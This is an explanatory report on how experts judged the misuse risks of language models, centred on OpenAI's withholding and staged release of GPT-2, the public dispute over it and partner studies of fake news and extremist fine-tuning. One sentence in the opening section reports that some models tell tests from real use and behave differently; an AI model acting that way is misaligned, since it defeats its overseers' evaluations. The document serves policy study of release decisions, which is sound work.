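# How experts judged the danger of new language models before their effects were known, 2019 to 2026

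## What it means to judge a danger in advance

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have to decide how to release each new model before anyone knows what people will do with it. Since 2019, several of these decisions have depended on predictions of harm. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 that year over fears of machine-written fake news, and in 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos because of its skill at breaking into software. Between those dates, researchers, officials and journalists warned of propaganda, election interference and biological weapons. Most of them had to reason from tests, analogies and theory because the harms had not happened yet or had barely begun.

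A language model learns to predict what comes next in a text. Its developer starts with a neural network, a set of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, can be adjusted. The developer feeds the network an immense amount of writing, and whenever the network predicts badly, the training procedure adjusts the weights. After enough training, the model can continue almost any text, so it can answer questions, draft a letter or write computer code. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some requests.

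Anyone who has a model's weights can run it. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send in requests (API access), which allows it to watch for misuse and close accounts. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence survey guided by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress that nobody can recall weights once they are published, and that users can remove the safeguards much more easily.

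### From capability to harm

Misuse, the deliberate use of a model to hurt someone, takes more than a capable model. Someone who wants to do harm must have access to the model and believe that it will help. The attempt must then succeed despite any defences the victim has. Even a successful attempt may do little damage, for example if a propagandist publishes a thousand fake articles but nobody reads them.

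The probability of harm is the probability that the model has the capability, multiplied by the probability of each later step given the steps before it. A laboratory test can establish whether the model has the capability and still leave the probability of every later step unknown.

*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) describes the middle steps of this chain for voice cloning, in which software imitates a particular person's speech. A fraudster first has to notice the technique, and may then have to convince a boss that it is worth the money. Someone on the team needs the skill to run it. It helps if the gang already runs telephone scams that could use a cloned voice without changing the plan, and if callers can easily fake the number that appears on the victim's screen, as they could in the United States. Finally, the method has to make money,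 and the gang will drop it if victims or banks catch on quickly.

Ovadya and Whittlestone did not find the number of obstacles reassuring. They argued that a technique nobody has misused so far may be anywhere along the path to harm, although researchers sometimes take the lack of misuse as a sign that it is harmless. Their example was Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expression in live video. It had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product, which would have made misuse far more likely. They called the way access grows an "access ratchet", because people rarely lose access to a tool once it has become cheap and simple. A demonstrated capability and a few years without misuse are therefore both weak evidence about whether a technique will cause harm.

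Even a model's capabilities are hard to establish. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between a model's results in pre-release tests and its behaviour in use. Tests often overstate how useful a model is in practice, because real tasks are messier. They can also miss a dangerous ability, because some models now distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each.

### Uplift and marginal risk

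Uplift is how much better someone does a harmful task with a model than without it. Researchers can measure it by giving the same task to two groups, one with the model and one with only the usual tools, such as a search engine.

Uplift depends heavily on who receives it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A state intelligence service may employ researchers who could make the discovery anyway, while a petty criminal may be unable to use a scientific paper at all. Which attackers fall in the zone depends on what the developer publishes. A new scientific insight mostly helps skilled groups that had nearly reached it, code helps less skilled groups, and weights help anyone who could not afford to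 train the model.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. To apply it to spear phishing, which is fraud by messages tailored to one victim, an analyst first names the threat and the people behind it, including their resources. The next two steps establish how much of this fraud happens without open models and what already protects people, such as spam filters. In the fourth step, the analyst looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk. The last two steps are to ask how easily new defences could be developed and to state the assumptions and uncertainties.

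Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They wrote that those studies were not necessarily flawed, but did not on their own demonstrate a marginal risk. They also did two trial analyses of their own. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They stated that this estimate assumed better models would not drastically change the balance between attack and defence. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could tune an open image model to depict a particular person, some of the models ran on an ordinary laptop, and there were already victims.

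The method has limits, some of which Kapoor and colleagues stated. It does not weigh the benefits of a release or the downsides of withholding a model, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in marginal risk can accumulate into a large one. If every developer compares its model only with the one released just before, each increase may look negligible while the total keeps growing.

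### When a delay is worth its cost

An example with invented numbers shows how these estimates affect the decision to release a model. A company has built a model that could help criminals write convincing fraudulent emails. It estimates a 25% chance that criminals will use the model, and losses of $40 million a month if they do, so the expected loss is $10 million a month. Email providers are working on a filter that will stop these messages, and they will finish it in twelve months whether or not the company releases the model. Honest users would gain $6 million a month from a release. Holding the model back would also cost a one-off $30 million for supervised testing with outside partners.

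If the company waits for the filter, it prevents $120 million in expected losses. It gives up $72 million in benefits and pays $30 million for the testing, so the net gain to society is $18 million. If a rival publishes an equivalent model after six months, criminals and honest users can both use that model from then on, and the first company's waiting no longer changes anything.

| | No rival | Rival publishes after six months |
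|---|---|---|
| Months in which the delay matters | 12 | 6 |
| Expected losses prevented | $120 million | $60 million |
| Benefits forgone | $72 million | $36 million |
| One-off cost of the delay | $30 million | $30 million |
| Net effect of the delay | +$18 million | −$6 million |
| Chance of criminal uptake at which the delay breaks even | about 21% | 27.5% |

The delay is worthwhile when *t* × (*pH* − *B*) is greater than *F*, where *t* is the number of months in which the delay matters, *p* the chance of criminal uptake, *H* the monthly loss if it happens, *B* the monthly benefit of the model and *F* the one-off cost. The rival halves *t*, which halves the gain from waiting, because the rival's release brings forward the benefits along with the harm. Waiting would still be worthwhile if there were no one-off cost, but the halved gain is smaller than *F*. The company's estimate of 25%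 lies between the two break-even points, so an error of a few percentage points could reverse either decision, and nobody can forecast the behaviour of criminals that precisely.

Shevlane and Dafoe held that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, and should not excuse a publication because somebody else would soon publish the same thing. In the example, the $18 million gain to society would return if the rival also waited a year and could rely on the tests already done. If each company assumes the other will release its model, both publish and that gain is lost. But the argument has much less practical force when the rival will publish regardless, because the company that waits is then worse off for waiting and achieves little.

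The example also assumes that the email providers can build their filter without access to the model. If they need to study its output, keeping the model completely secret would delay the filter, and the company would do better to share the model with them first.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described the general difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in the life of a technology, people can still change it cheaply but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, change is slow and expensive because industries and habits have grown up around the technology. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for governments that regulate AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for firm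 evidence may leave people exposed.

Open-weight release brings on the second half of the dilemma unusually fast. Control over most technologies is lost over years, but a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control in a day. A company that waits can still publish next month. This difference is a reason for caution that the invented sum above leaves out, though waiting only helps if the company learns something in the meantime. One way to learn is a staged release, in which the developer publishes weaker versions first and watches what people do with them, but the lessons apply to the strong version only as far as the weaker ones resemble it.

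### Precedents before 2019

Researchers in other fields had argued about dangerous knowledge for much longer. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program commonly tells its maker in private, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Practitioners call this coordinated or responsible disclosure. Advocates of "full disclosure" prefer to publish as early as possible, so that potential victims know as much as their attackers. Both camps expect the flaw to become public eventually and can usually count on a repair.

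Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that AI researchers could count on a fix like a software patch. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. But people can use a model that imitates humans to exploit social habits, which are much harder to change. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to pose as a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, a habit nobody would want to abolish.

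Biologists had their own dispute in 2011 and 2012, over the bird flu virus H5N1. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as a stand-in for humans. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals omit the details that would let others repeat the work. Supporters of publication answered that health agencies needed to know which mutations to watch for. Neither side could cite an attack or an averted pandemic as evidence. The board reversed its position in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and *Nature* and *Science* soon published the two papers.

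Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) drew on both precedents in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The 26 authors, three of them at OpenAI, wrote it after a workshop in Oxford and considered technology that was plausible within five years. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, make new ones possible, and make attacks in general more effective, better targeted and harder to trace. A leading example was spear phishing, which is limited by the skilled labour needed to research each victim. Automation could remove that limit.

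*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) left open whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold findings for security reasons. It proposed studying pre-publication risk assessments and "central access", under which customers use a system without holding its technical details. It also warned against using fears of misuse to justify secrecy that really protected a company's competitive position. OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 a year later was the first test of these ideas on a language model.

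### Checking a prediction afterwards

Brundage and colleagues offered their scenarios as illustrations, not definitive forecasts, which makes them hard to judge right or wrong. Even a firmer warning usually combines several claims. Someone who predicts that criminals will use cloned voices to empty company bank accounts may be right about one part and wrong about another, so it helps to separate five points.

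The simplest point to check is occurrence, whether such thefts happened at all. Timing is whether they happened when the forecaster expected, which matters because defenders can use ten years' warning differently from one year's. Scale is how many thefts there were, and severity is how much harm each one did. A million fraudulent calls that fool almost nobody are a large problem of low severity, and one call that bankrupts a firm is the reverse. The last point is route, how the thieves reached their victims. If the forecaster expected them to target companies, but they instead ring pensioners and pose as grandchildren in trouble, then the forecaster foresaw the tool but not the victims, and companies will have trained their accountants while the pensioners had no protection.

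Precautions make it harder to tell afterwards whether a warning was right. A warning is usually a claim about what will happen if nobody acts, and that condition no longer holds once a developer restricts its model or a bank changes its procedures. A year without harm could then follow either from a sound warning and an effective precaution or from a false alarm. In the invented example, if the company's estimate of 25% was exactly right, then three times out of four it would have guarded against criminals who were never going to come. In the case without a rival, its decision to wait would still have been correct given what it knew.

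When a predicted harm does not occur, precautions may have prevented it, but that explanation can be used to defend any warning, so it needs limits. The most useful evidence comes from cases where the precaution was missing, such as when another developer published a comparable model without restrictions. The length of time without harm also matters, since a six-month delay cannot explain five years without harm. Records of failed attempts help show whether anyone was trying. If comparable models have circulated freely for years and the expected attackers have shown no interest, the warning was wrong about whether the harm would occur, or at least about when, whatever precautions the first developer took.

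Some harm also goes unrecorded. Bengio and colleagues report that even for AI-assisted scams and fake intimate images, where individual cases are well documented, there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe they are.

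## GPT-2 in 2019: why OpenAI withheld the model and who objected

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, announced the language model GPT-2 and declined to publish the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model trained to predict the next word in eight million web pages. As a rough filter for quality, the researchers had picked pages that Reddit users linked to and other users approved of. GPT-2 was much the same kind of model as its predecessor, GPT, but had more than ten times as many parameters (also called weights), with 1.5 billion.

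### What GPT-2 could do and what OpenAI published

Earlier programs had trouble staying on a subject. In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, recalled searching the output of his own dialogue system in late 2016 for a single sentence that fitted the conversation. GPT-2 could sometimes keep to a subject for a page or more. In the best-known sample, OpenAI's researchers gave it two sentences about scientists who had found English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued with a news story that included an evolutionary biologist named Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz. Lowe thought that a colleague shown the story a day earlier would not have believed a machine wrote it.

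In the LAMBADA test, a model has to supply the next word of a passage, and the right word is clear only from the wider context. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 was right 63% of the time, compared with a previous record of 59% and a human score above 95%. GPT-2 could also answer questions, summarise and translate a little without training for those tasks, although specialised systems did all of them better.

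OpenAI openly reported that GPT-2 repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. It said the model produced a reasonable passage about half the time on subjects that were common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but could do badly on technical subjects.

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters. It published the smallest, along with a technical paper and the code for generating text, and withheld the three larger models, the training data and the training code. The licence for the small model asked users to use it responsibly and to label what they made with it. Shevlane observed in *The Artefacts of Intelligence* that the licence did not define responsible use and may not have been enforceable.

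### Why OpenAI held the model back

OpenAI said it withheld the model because it was concerned that people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

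Shevlane's dissertation gives a fuller account, based on interviews with 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. A senior OpenAI employee, under the pseudonym Cameron, said that staff had spent 2018 playing with early versions and asking whether they had built "deep fakes for text". Some colleagues told him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. At an airport around the turn of the year, he generated false stories about Theresa May and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was startled by how good they had become. He posted samples for his colleagues, noting how many attempts each had taken, and they grew more worried.

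OpenAI had reasons besides fear of misuse for withholding the model. Cameron described the decision as partly symbolic, a chance to do something other than the default. In January 2019, Google researchers had also published a post about a related model that listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. Cameron and his colleagues concluded that others would soon be discussing this ability, and they wanted to frame the discussion first.

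### The feared misuses and the evidence for them

OpenAI named four kinds of malicious use but offered thin evidence for them. It wrote that it could "imagine" these uses, a weaker claim than it made for good uses such as writing assistants, which it said it could "anticipate".

| Misuse OpenAI named | Evidence in the February 2019 announcement |
|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | Hand-picked samples of invented news |
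| Impersonating people online | A general remark that the model adapts to the style of its prompt |
| Abusive or faked posts on social media | A version retrained on Amazon reviews, which could write a review for a chosen star rating and product category |
| Spam and phishing | No separate test |

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, later agreed that this was not enough. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to support its warnings about each misuse, and had done none to support the one about impersonation. He named one exception, a study comparing synthetic news articles with real ones, but it does not appear in the February announcement, which relied on the samples.

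Packt Hub, a technology site, reported that the security group AI Village thought criminals could use GPT-2 to automate spear phishing. There was some evidence for this, since a program called SNAP_R, which two data scientists had presented in 2016, learned to write phishing tweets aimed at particular users. An older and weaker kind of model could already do part of the job, which made the warning plausible but also made it less clear how much GPT-2 would add.

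All of this evidence concerned what the model could write. OpenAI did not estimate what propagandists already paid human writers, how much GPT-2 would save them, or whether it would persuade readers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a list of bullet points instead of a rigorous risk assessment, and had kept outsiders from doing one. Clark explained at the time, in a statement to the *Guardian* that BetaNews' *Fake news* reprinted, that nobody can anticipate everything a model can do without testing it, and that many people outside OpenAI were better at thinking up malicious uses. That is a sensible reason for caution, but also a reason to let those people examine the model.

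### How "concerns" became "too dangerous to release"

OpenAI emailed selected journalists before the announcement, on the condition that they not publish until a set time, and let a few of them use the full model. When the *Guardian* entered the opening line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the model produced a plausible continuation. When given a news story, it produced invented quotations from politicians. The journalists' articles appeared together on 14 February.

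Headlines varied in how much of OpenAI's doubt they conveyed. BetaNews wrote that GPT-2 "may be too dangerous to be released". Nieman Lab's *A new AI fake-news generator may be “too dangerous to release”* (2019) also kept the "may" but put the rest in quotation marks, as if quoting someone. The *Independent*'s headline on 15 February, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), dropped the "may" and attributed the claim to GPT-2's creators. *Wired* called GPT-2 the text generator "that's too dangerous to make public", and a *Guardian* columnist told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse.

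OpenAI's announcement did not use the words "too dangerous". Its email to journalists, quoted by the technology news site The Next Web, contained the same passage about withholding the model as the public post. OpenAI's representatives later said they had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but had not been sure it was safe, and that they were more worried about text generators in general than about this one.

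The phrase is a fair summary of the decision to withhold a model over fears of misuse, but only if it keeps the word "may". The headline without that word presents a possible danger as an established one. The Next Web partly blamed OpenAI, whose message to reporters was half about a particular system and half about the ethics of releasing such systems, which made the two easy to confuse.

### The charge of publicity-seeking

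Many researchers thought the confusion was deliberate. François Chollet, creator of the widely used programming library Keras, called the decision a fear-mongering publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of using the phrase "too dangerous to release" as clickbait. The language researcher Matt Gardner pointed out that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had, and concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up".

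Zachary Lipton, writing on his blog *Approximately Correct* the same week, thought both sides were partly right. He found it plausible that the fake articles had alarmed OpenAI's staff. But he also thought they had probably orchestrated the coverage, and that OpenAI had a history of using its blog to win outsize attention for immature work. When a reader objected that OpenAI wanted to start a discussion, Lipton replied that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start a serious discussion.

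Lowe conceded that outsiders could not rule out that OpenAI wanted attention, since more attention probably brings a non-profit more donations. He believed OpenAI's account largely because he knew the people involved. But he argued that the questions OpenAI had raised deserved an answer even if it was greedy for attention. This seems right, because a laboratory's motives are a reason to check its claims more carefully, but they are not evidence about whether criminals would find a model useful.

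Shevlane's interviews support both readings. The staff he spoke to described both real worry and a wish to shape the public discussion before Google did. He added that the suspicion would have been hard to avoid in any case. A laboratory that warns of a powerful new ability is also claiming credit for creating it, and university researchers already resented how much credit the industrial laboratories received.

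### Scientific norms and shut-out academics

AI researchers were used to publishing their models. Google had released BERT, the best-known language model before GPT-2, less than six months earlier, and others had already built a great deal on it. EFF feared that OpenAI's example would give private laboratories an excuse to publish less, and that an "arms race between corporate giants" would replace a shared research effort. According to VentureBeat, Anandkumar argued that withholding GPT-2 hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, who had the least access to resources, while doing little to stop malicious groups from copying it.

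EFF also rejected the comparison with computer security. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", but there was no vendor to notify, no fix to wait for and no publication date.

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, regretted losing the applications and start-up companies that tinkerers could have built on the model. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, also of OpenAI, defended the decision on a live-streamed panel, recorded in TWIML's *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019). They said that OpenAI was not highly confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones, and that it was considering giving vetted researchers access. Vetted access would address much of the academics' complaint, but OpenAI had not arranged it before briefing the press.

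### Whether the model was strong enough to matter

In February 2019 two Stanford researchers debated whether OpenAI should release the full GPT-2 model in *The Gradient*, an online magazine about AI. Hugh Zhang called for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, and Eric Zelikman replied with *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*.

Zhang found contradictions in the unicorn story: the animals were named for their single distinctive horn in one sentence and had four horns in the next, and a recent discovery became a mystery two centuries old. He added that a prompt about talking unicorns makes nonsense hard to notice. He concluded that nobody could directly misuse any of the samples OpenAI had shown.

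Other critics said the advance was ordinary. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had improved on the record for predicting Wikipedia text by 0.8 points, "so it's dangerous now". Lipton called GPT-2 good work, but said that any of dozens of laboratories might have produced something similar within a month or two. He noted that he had trained networks to write fake product reviews in 2015.

The joke relied on a result that made the advance look small. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, fell from 18.3 to 17.5 on the Wikipedia test. Zelikman pointed instead to LAMBADA, a test that depends more on following a long passage, where perplexity fell from 99 to 8.6. He agreed that the improvement came mostly from more data and computing power, but replied that it was still an improvement.

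Zelikman also thought Zhang was focusing on the wrong misuse. He worried about astroturfing, the faking of popular support, which requires thousands of short comments rather than long, coherent stories. When the American telecommunications regulator consulted the public on net neutrality, somebody flooded it with fake comments, which were recognizable because their wording was nearly identical. GPT-2 could word each comment differently at almost no cost. Zelikman also doubted that fake news had ever needed to be consistent, since it only had to repeat roughly what the headline said.

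Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, raised a different objection, joking that every new human can spread fake news too and asking whether people should stop having babies. Lowe took the point seriously. He acknowledged that governments already hired thousands of people to write slanted comments, but said a machine would let groups without that money do the same and let governments do far more of it. He expected influence to grow with volume, because people are swayed by how many others seem to hold a view.

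Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor who studied disinformation, doubted that the ability to produce false text in bulk would affect most disinformation. He argued in the Berkman Klein Center's *Could ‘fake text’ be the next global political threat?* (2019) that the most damaging false stories come from political extremists and trolls and stir up existing hatred. His objection was more serious than those based on GPT-2's mistakes, such as giving a unicorn the wrong number of horns. A better model would soon have fixed those mistakes, but propagandists did not lack text in the first place.

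Zhang also made an argument that would apply to stronger models. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, which lose most of their power once people know about them. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, he argued, while Photoshop did little damage because everyone knew. Zelikman replied that people mostly use pictures to support what they are told in words, and cannot stop trusting words so easily. If machine-written comments became common, he thought, websites might have to verify every user's identity, or people might retreat into small circles they already trusted, and he disliked both outcomes. Zhang's argument also supports publicizing what the technology can do more than it supports releasing the weights, because alarming headlines had already told millions of people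 that machines could write fake news. Zhang, however, thought that people would learn more from tools anyone could try.

### Whether others could rebuild it, and whether defenders needed it

Jeremy Howard estimated the cost of copying GPT-2 in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). He had helped develop the methods behind such models and co-founded fast.ai, which teaches people to use them. The original GPT had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need eighty processors for a month. A rented server with eight processors cost about $5,300 a month, so ten would cost roughly $50,000. He doubled that to about $100,000 to allow for mistakes. Alternatively, someone could buy eight processors for about $20,000 in total and train the model over ten months.

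Almost everybody agreed that a copy of GPT-2 would appear soon. Howard expected it to take at least a couple of months, and Zelikman, who supported OpenAI, expected a few months. People disagreed about whether the delay was useful. Lipton thought it achieved nothing, while Howard valued the time to prepare. He compared a release without warning to a "zero-day" attack, which exploits a software flaw before anyone has had a chance to defend against it.

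But Howard thought the price would not prevent the most likely serious misuse, a foreign government stepping up an existing disinformation campaign, because a government could easily find $100,000. It would instead exclude small organisations, including many that might help with defence. He believed the only practical way to detect and counter machine-written propaganda was to use the same tools, and that a large community would do this better than one laboratory. Zelikman admitted that the worst actors could build their own model, and took this as a reason for laws on how companies and governments use such systems. He proposed lending GPT-2 to non-profit institutions under contract for defence and research.

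Some of the objections weaken each other. If GPT-2 was too limited to help a propagandist, defenders had no urgent need of it, and if anyone could rebuild it, academics had lost little. Anandkumar's version avoids the second problem, because spending $100,000 to rebuild the model would be easy for a government but hard for a student. Howard wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should publish, since he expected release to bring misuse sooner and withholding to leave fewer defences.

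### The argument from precedent

OpenAI's supporters argued that withholding GPT-2 made sense even if it was not dangerous. Language models were improving quickly, so a dangerous one would probably come, and researchers who had always published everything would not change their habits quickly when it did. The supporters thought it was better to start with a model where wrongly withholding or releasing it would do little harm. Cameron told Shevlane that if the field did not begin changing its norms while this still seemed like a big joke, it would not be ready in five years, when it mattered. Zelikman called GPT-2 "a good toy example", and Lowe proposed a workshop and a safety checklist for researchers to complete before publishing.

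The argument persuaded at least one person, Connor Leahy, whom warnings about misuse had not convinced. In June 2019 Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had rebuilt the largest model and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. Clark talked to him about Russian disinformation, and Leahy took the danger more seriously but still leaned towards publishing. Then Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm. Shlegeris valued OpenAI's decision as an early step towards the norms of caution that the field would need before anyone built far more powerful systems. Leahy immediately decided not to publish, because he did not want to become famous as the first person to break such a norm. He came to think that researchers should be able to take their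 time over a release without being mocked for it.

The argument allows that GPT-2 may be harmless, so evidence that the model was harmless cannot refute the argument. But it depends on the empirical claim that caution in 2019 would make caution more likely later, and several things would count against that claim.

Clark came to suspect that the slow release had encouraged people to build and publish similar models to prove OpenAI wrong, and that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had simply published its own. He was closely involved, but his impression can't be tested. If he is right, the slow release weakened the norm it was meant to establish. A false alarm may also reduce trust in later warnings, because the public may remember GPT-2 as the harmless program that its makers called too dangerous, even though they never used those words.

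Practising restraint on a weak model might also fail to prepare anyone for a strong one, if restraint fails whenever a rival has something to gain. In *Pretrained AI Models*, Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019) argued that voluntary restraint is especially weak in AI because whole groups of researchers compete for the top place on the same public rankings and cannot easily step back. They added that knowing something can be done often spurs others more than a description of how to do it, and OpenAI had already made public that a model like GPT-2 could be built. The three worked at the software company Salesforce, which released a comparable model the same month, so they had an interest in the conclusion, but their point about competition holds regardless.

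The argument also has no limit, since a laboratory could withhold any harmless model for practice. Zhang suggested setting one by having OpenAI commit to a specific publication date if it thought the public needed time to adjust. Zelikman said he would probably have favoured a delay of some months if he had believed lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem in a known time. He did not believe this, and he thought an open-ended refusal would do more to get their attention.

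## GPT-2's staged release: what nine months of study found and how the forecast aged

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four steps between February and November 2019, each time with a larger model. It did not announce this plan at the start and only began calling the process a "staged release" in May, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

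| Month in 2019 | Parameters of the published model | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of a report on the release, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Final report, a stronger detector |

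(OpenAI had at first given slightly lower counts for the three smaller models.)

At each step OpenAI could cancel the next release, but it could not withdraw models it had already published. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports what OpenAI and its partners learned during the staged release.

### The partner agreements

OpenAI gave four outside groups access to the larger models before releasing them to the public. Researchers at Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied its use for extremist propaganda. A group at the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting GPT-2's output, and one at the University of Oregon studied the model's biases.

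Under the terms, a partner could use the model only for an approved project, had to report on its work every four weeks, and had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. The terms limited OpenAI's legal liability but not the partner's.

Four groups were not many for the questions OpenAI wanted answered. A senior employee told Shevlane that he was alarmed in April 2019 when a colleague on the policy team pointed out how little research they had to base a good decision on. Other researchers found OpenAI's terms too restrictive to be useful. Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington recalled that OpenAI offered his team a demonstration version of one of the smaller withheld models, without the weights or control over how the model selected words. The team built its own model instead.

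### Whom OpenAI watched, and whom it could not see

Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible misusers into three tiers. The lowest tier was people with little skill or money who acted out of ideology or curiosity. The middle tier could program well enough to build a harmful product, such as a tool for spamming websites. The highest tier was "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, many of them backed by states.

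OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but the discussion had declined by mid-May, and those involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. The staff thought press coverage had caused the early interest. By November they had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for it. They concluded that the lower tiers were a less immediate threat than they had thought.

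This monitoring could not reveal what capable groups did in private. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the highest tier was the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to tracking that tier. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but did not say for what purpose.

This blind spot matters more for judging the forecast than for judging the release. A state agency could afford to build its own copy, so withholding the model mostly hindered the people on the forums, whom OpenAI could watch. A greater weakness in the evidence for releasing the full model was that the 774-million-parameter version had been public for only eleven weeks, which is little time for anyone to build a criminal business on it.

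### Whether readers believed the stories

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether GPT-2 could write credible false news. They gave it the opening of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and let it write the rest. In the first survey, each of the three larger models wrote 20 versions, and readers saw the three or four most readable from each. Readers judged the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. For the two largest models, the rate was about 75%, statistically similar to the rate for real *Times* articles. In August OpenAI had reported a somewhat wider gap in one group of readers, 72% for GPT-2 against 83% for the *Times*.

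Picking the best stories by hand reasonably imitates a small propaganda office with an editor, but it shows little about the large volume of automatic text that OpenAI had warned of. Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study without hand-picking. They took 300 stories from each model and used a program to remove stray advertisements and similar unwanted text. They recruited 200 people per model through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed each person a different story. Each reader rated the story from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity, and the researchers converted the total to a score out of 10.

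| Parameters | Mean credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. The full model's advantage was mainly in its best outputs. Nineteen readers gave it perfect marks, compared with 14 for the next largest model.

The readers' comments help explain why the scores were so close. Larger models made fewer factual mistakes, but readers cared more about whether a story sounded plausible, and they often explained the mistakes away. One found a story credible because it sounded like something President Trump would let happen. One complaint was about a story in which the United States and North Korea had already fought two nuclear wars. Some readers suspected "fake news", but none indicated that a machine might have written the text.

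These results support part of the February warning, since GPT-2 could write false news that many people found credible. However, they come from a single news event, and Kreps and McCain measured whether people found a story credible, not whether it changed their opinions or they would have shared it.

In August the survey results made OpenAI "generally more cautious about releasing language models", but it still published the 774-million-parameter model. In November it wrote that the full model's small gain over that model in the surveys made it more inclined to publish the full one. This argument from marginal risk has the weakness that Bengio and colleagues describe, because OpenAI itself had published the model it used for comparison. The full model's gain over the May version was more than four times as large.

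### Extremist propaganda

At Middlebury, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie studied whether an extremist group could use GPT-2 to produce propaganda. They fine-tuned four versions of the model, training each one further on a small, specialised collection of texts. One version was trained on the manifestos of white supremacist killers, another on speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, and the other two on anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writings. The researchers then had each version continue a text beginning "The greatest danger facing the world today is" about 50 times.

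The researchers could not score ideology directly, so they compared each version's most distinctive words and checked whether a sorting program could separate the four sets of texts by topic. Both tests showed that the versions had picked up the vocabulary of their sources. The versions reproduced their sources' arguments less reliably. The white supremacist version once generated text calling for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos had listed arguments against Christianity in order to refute them.

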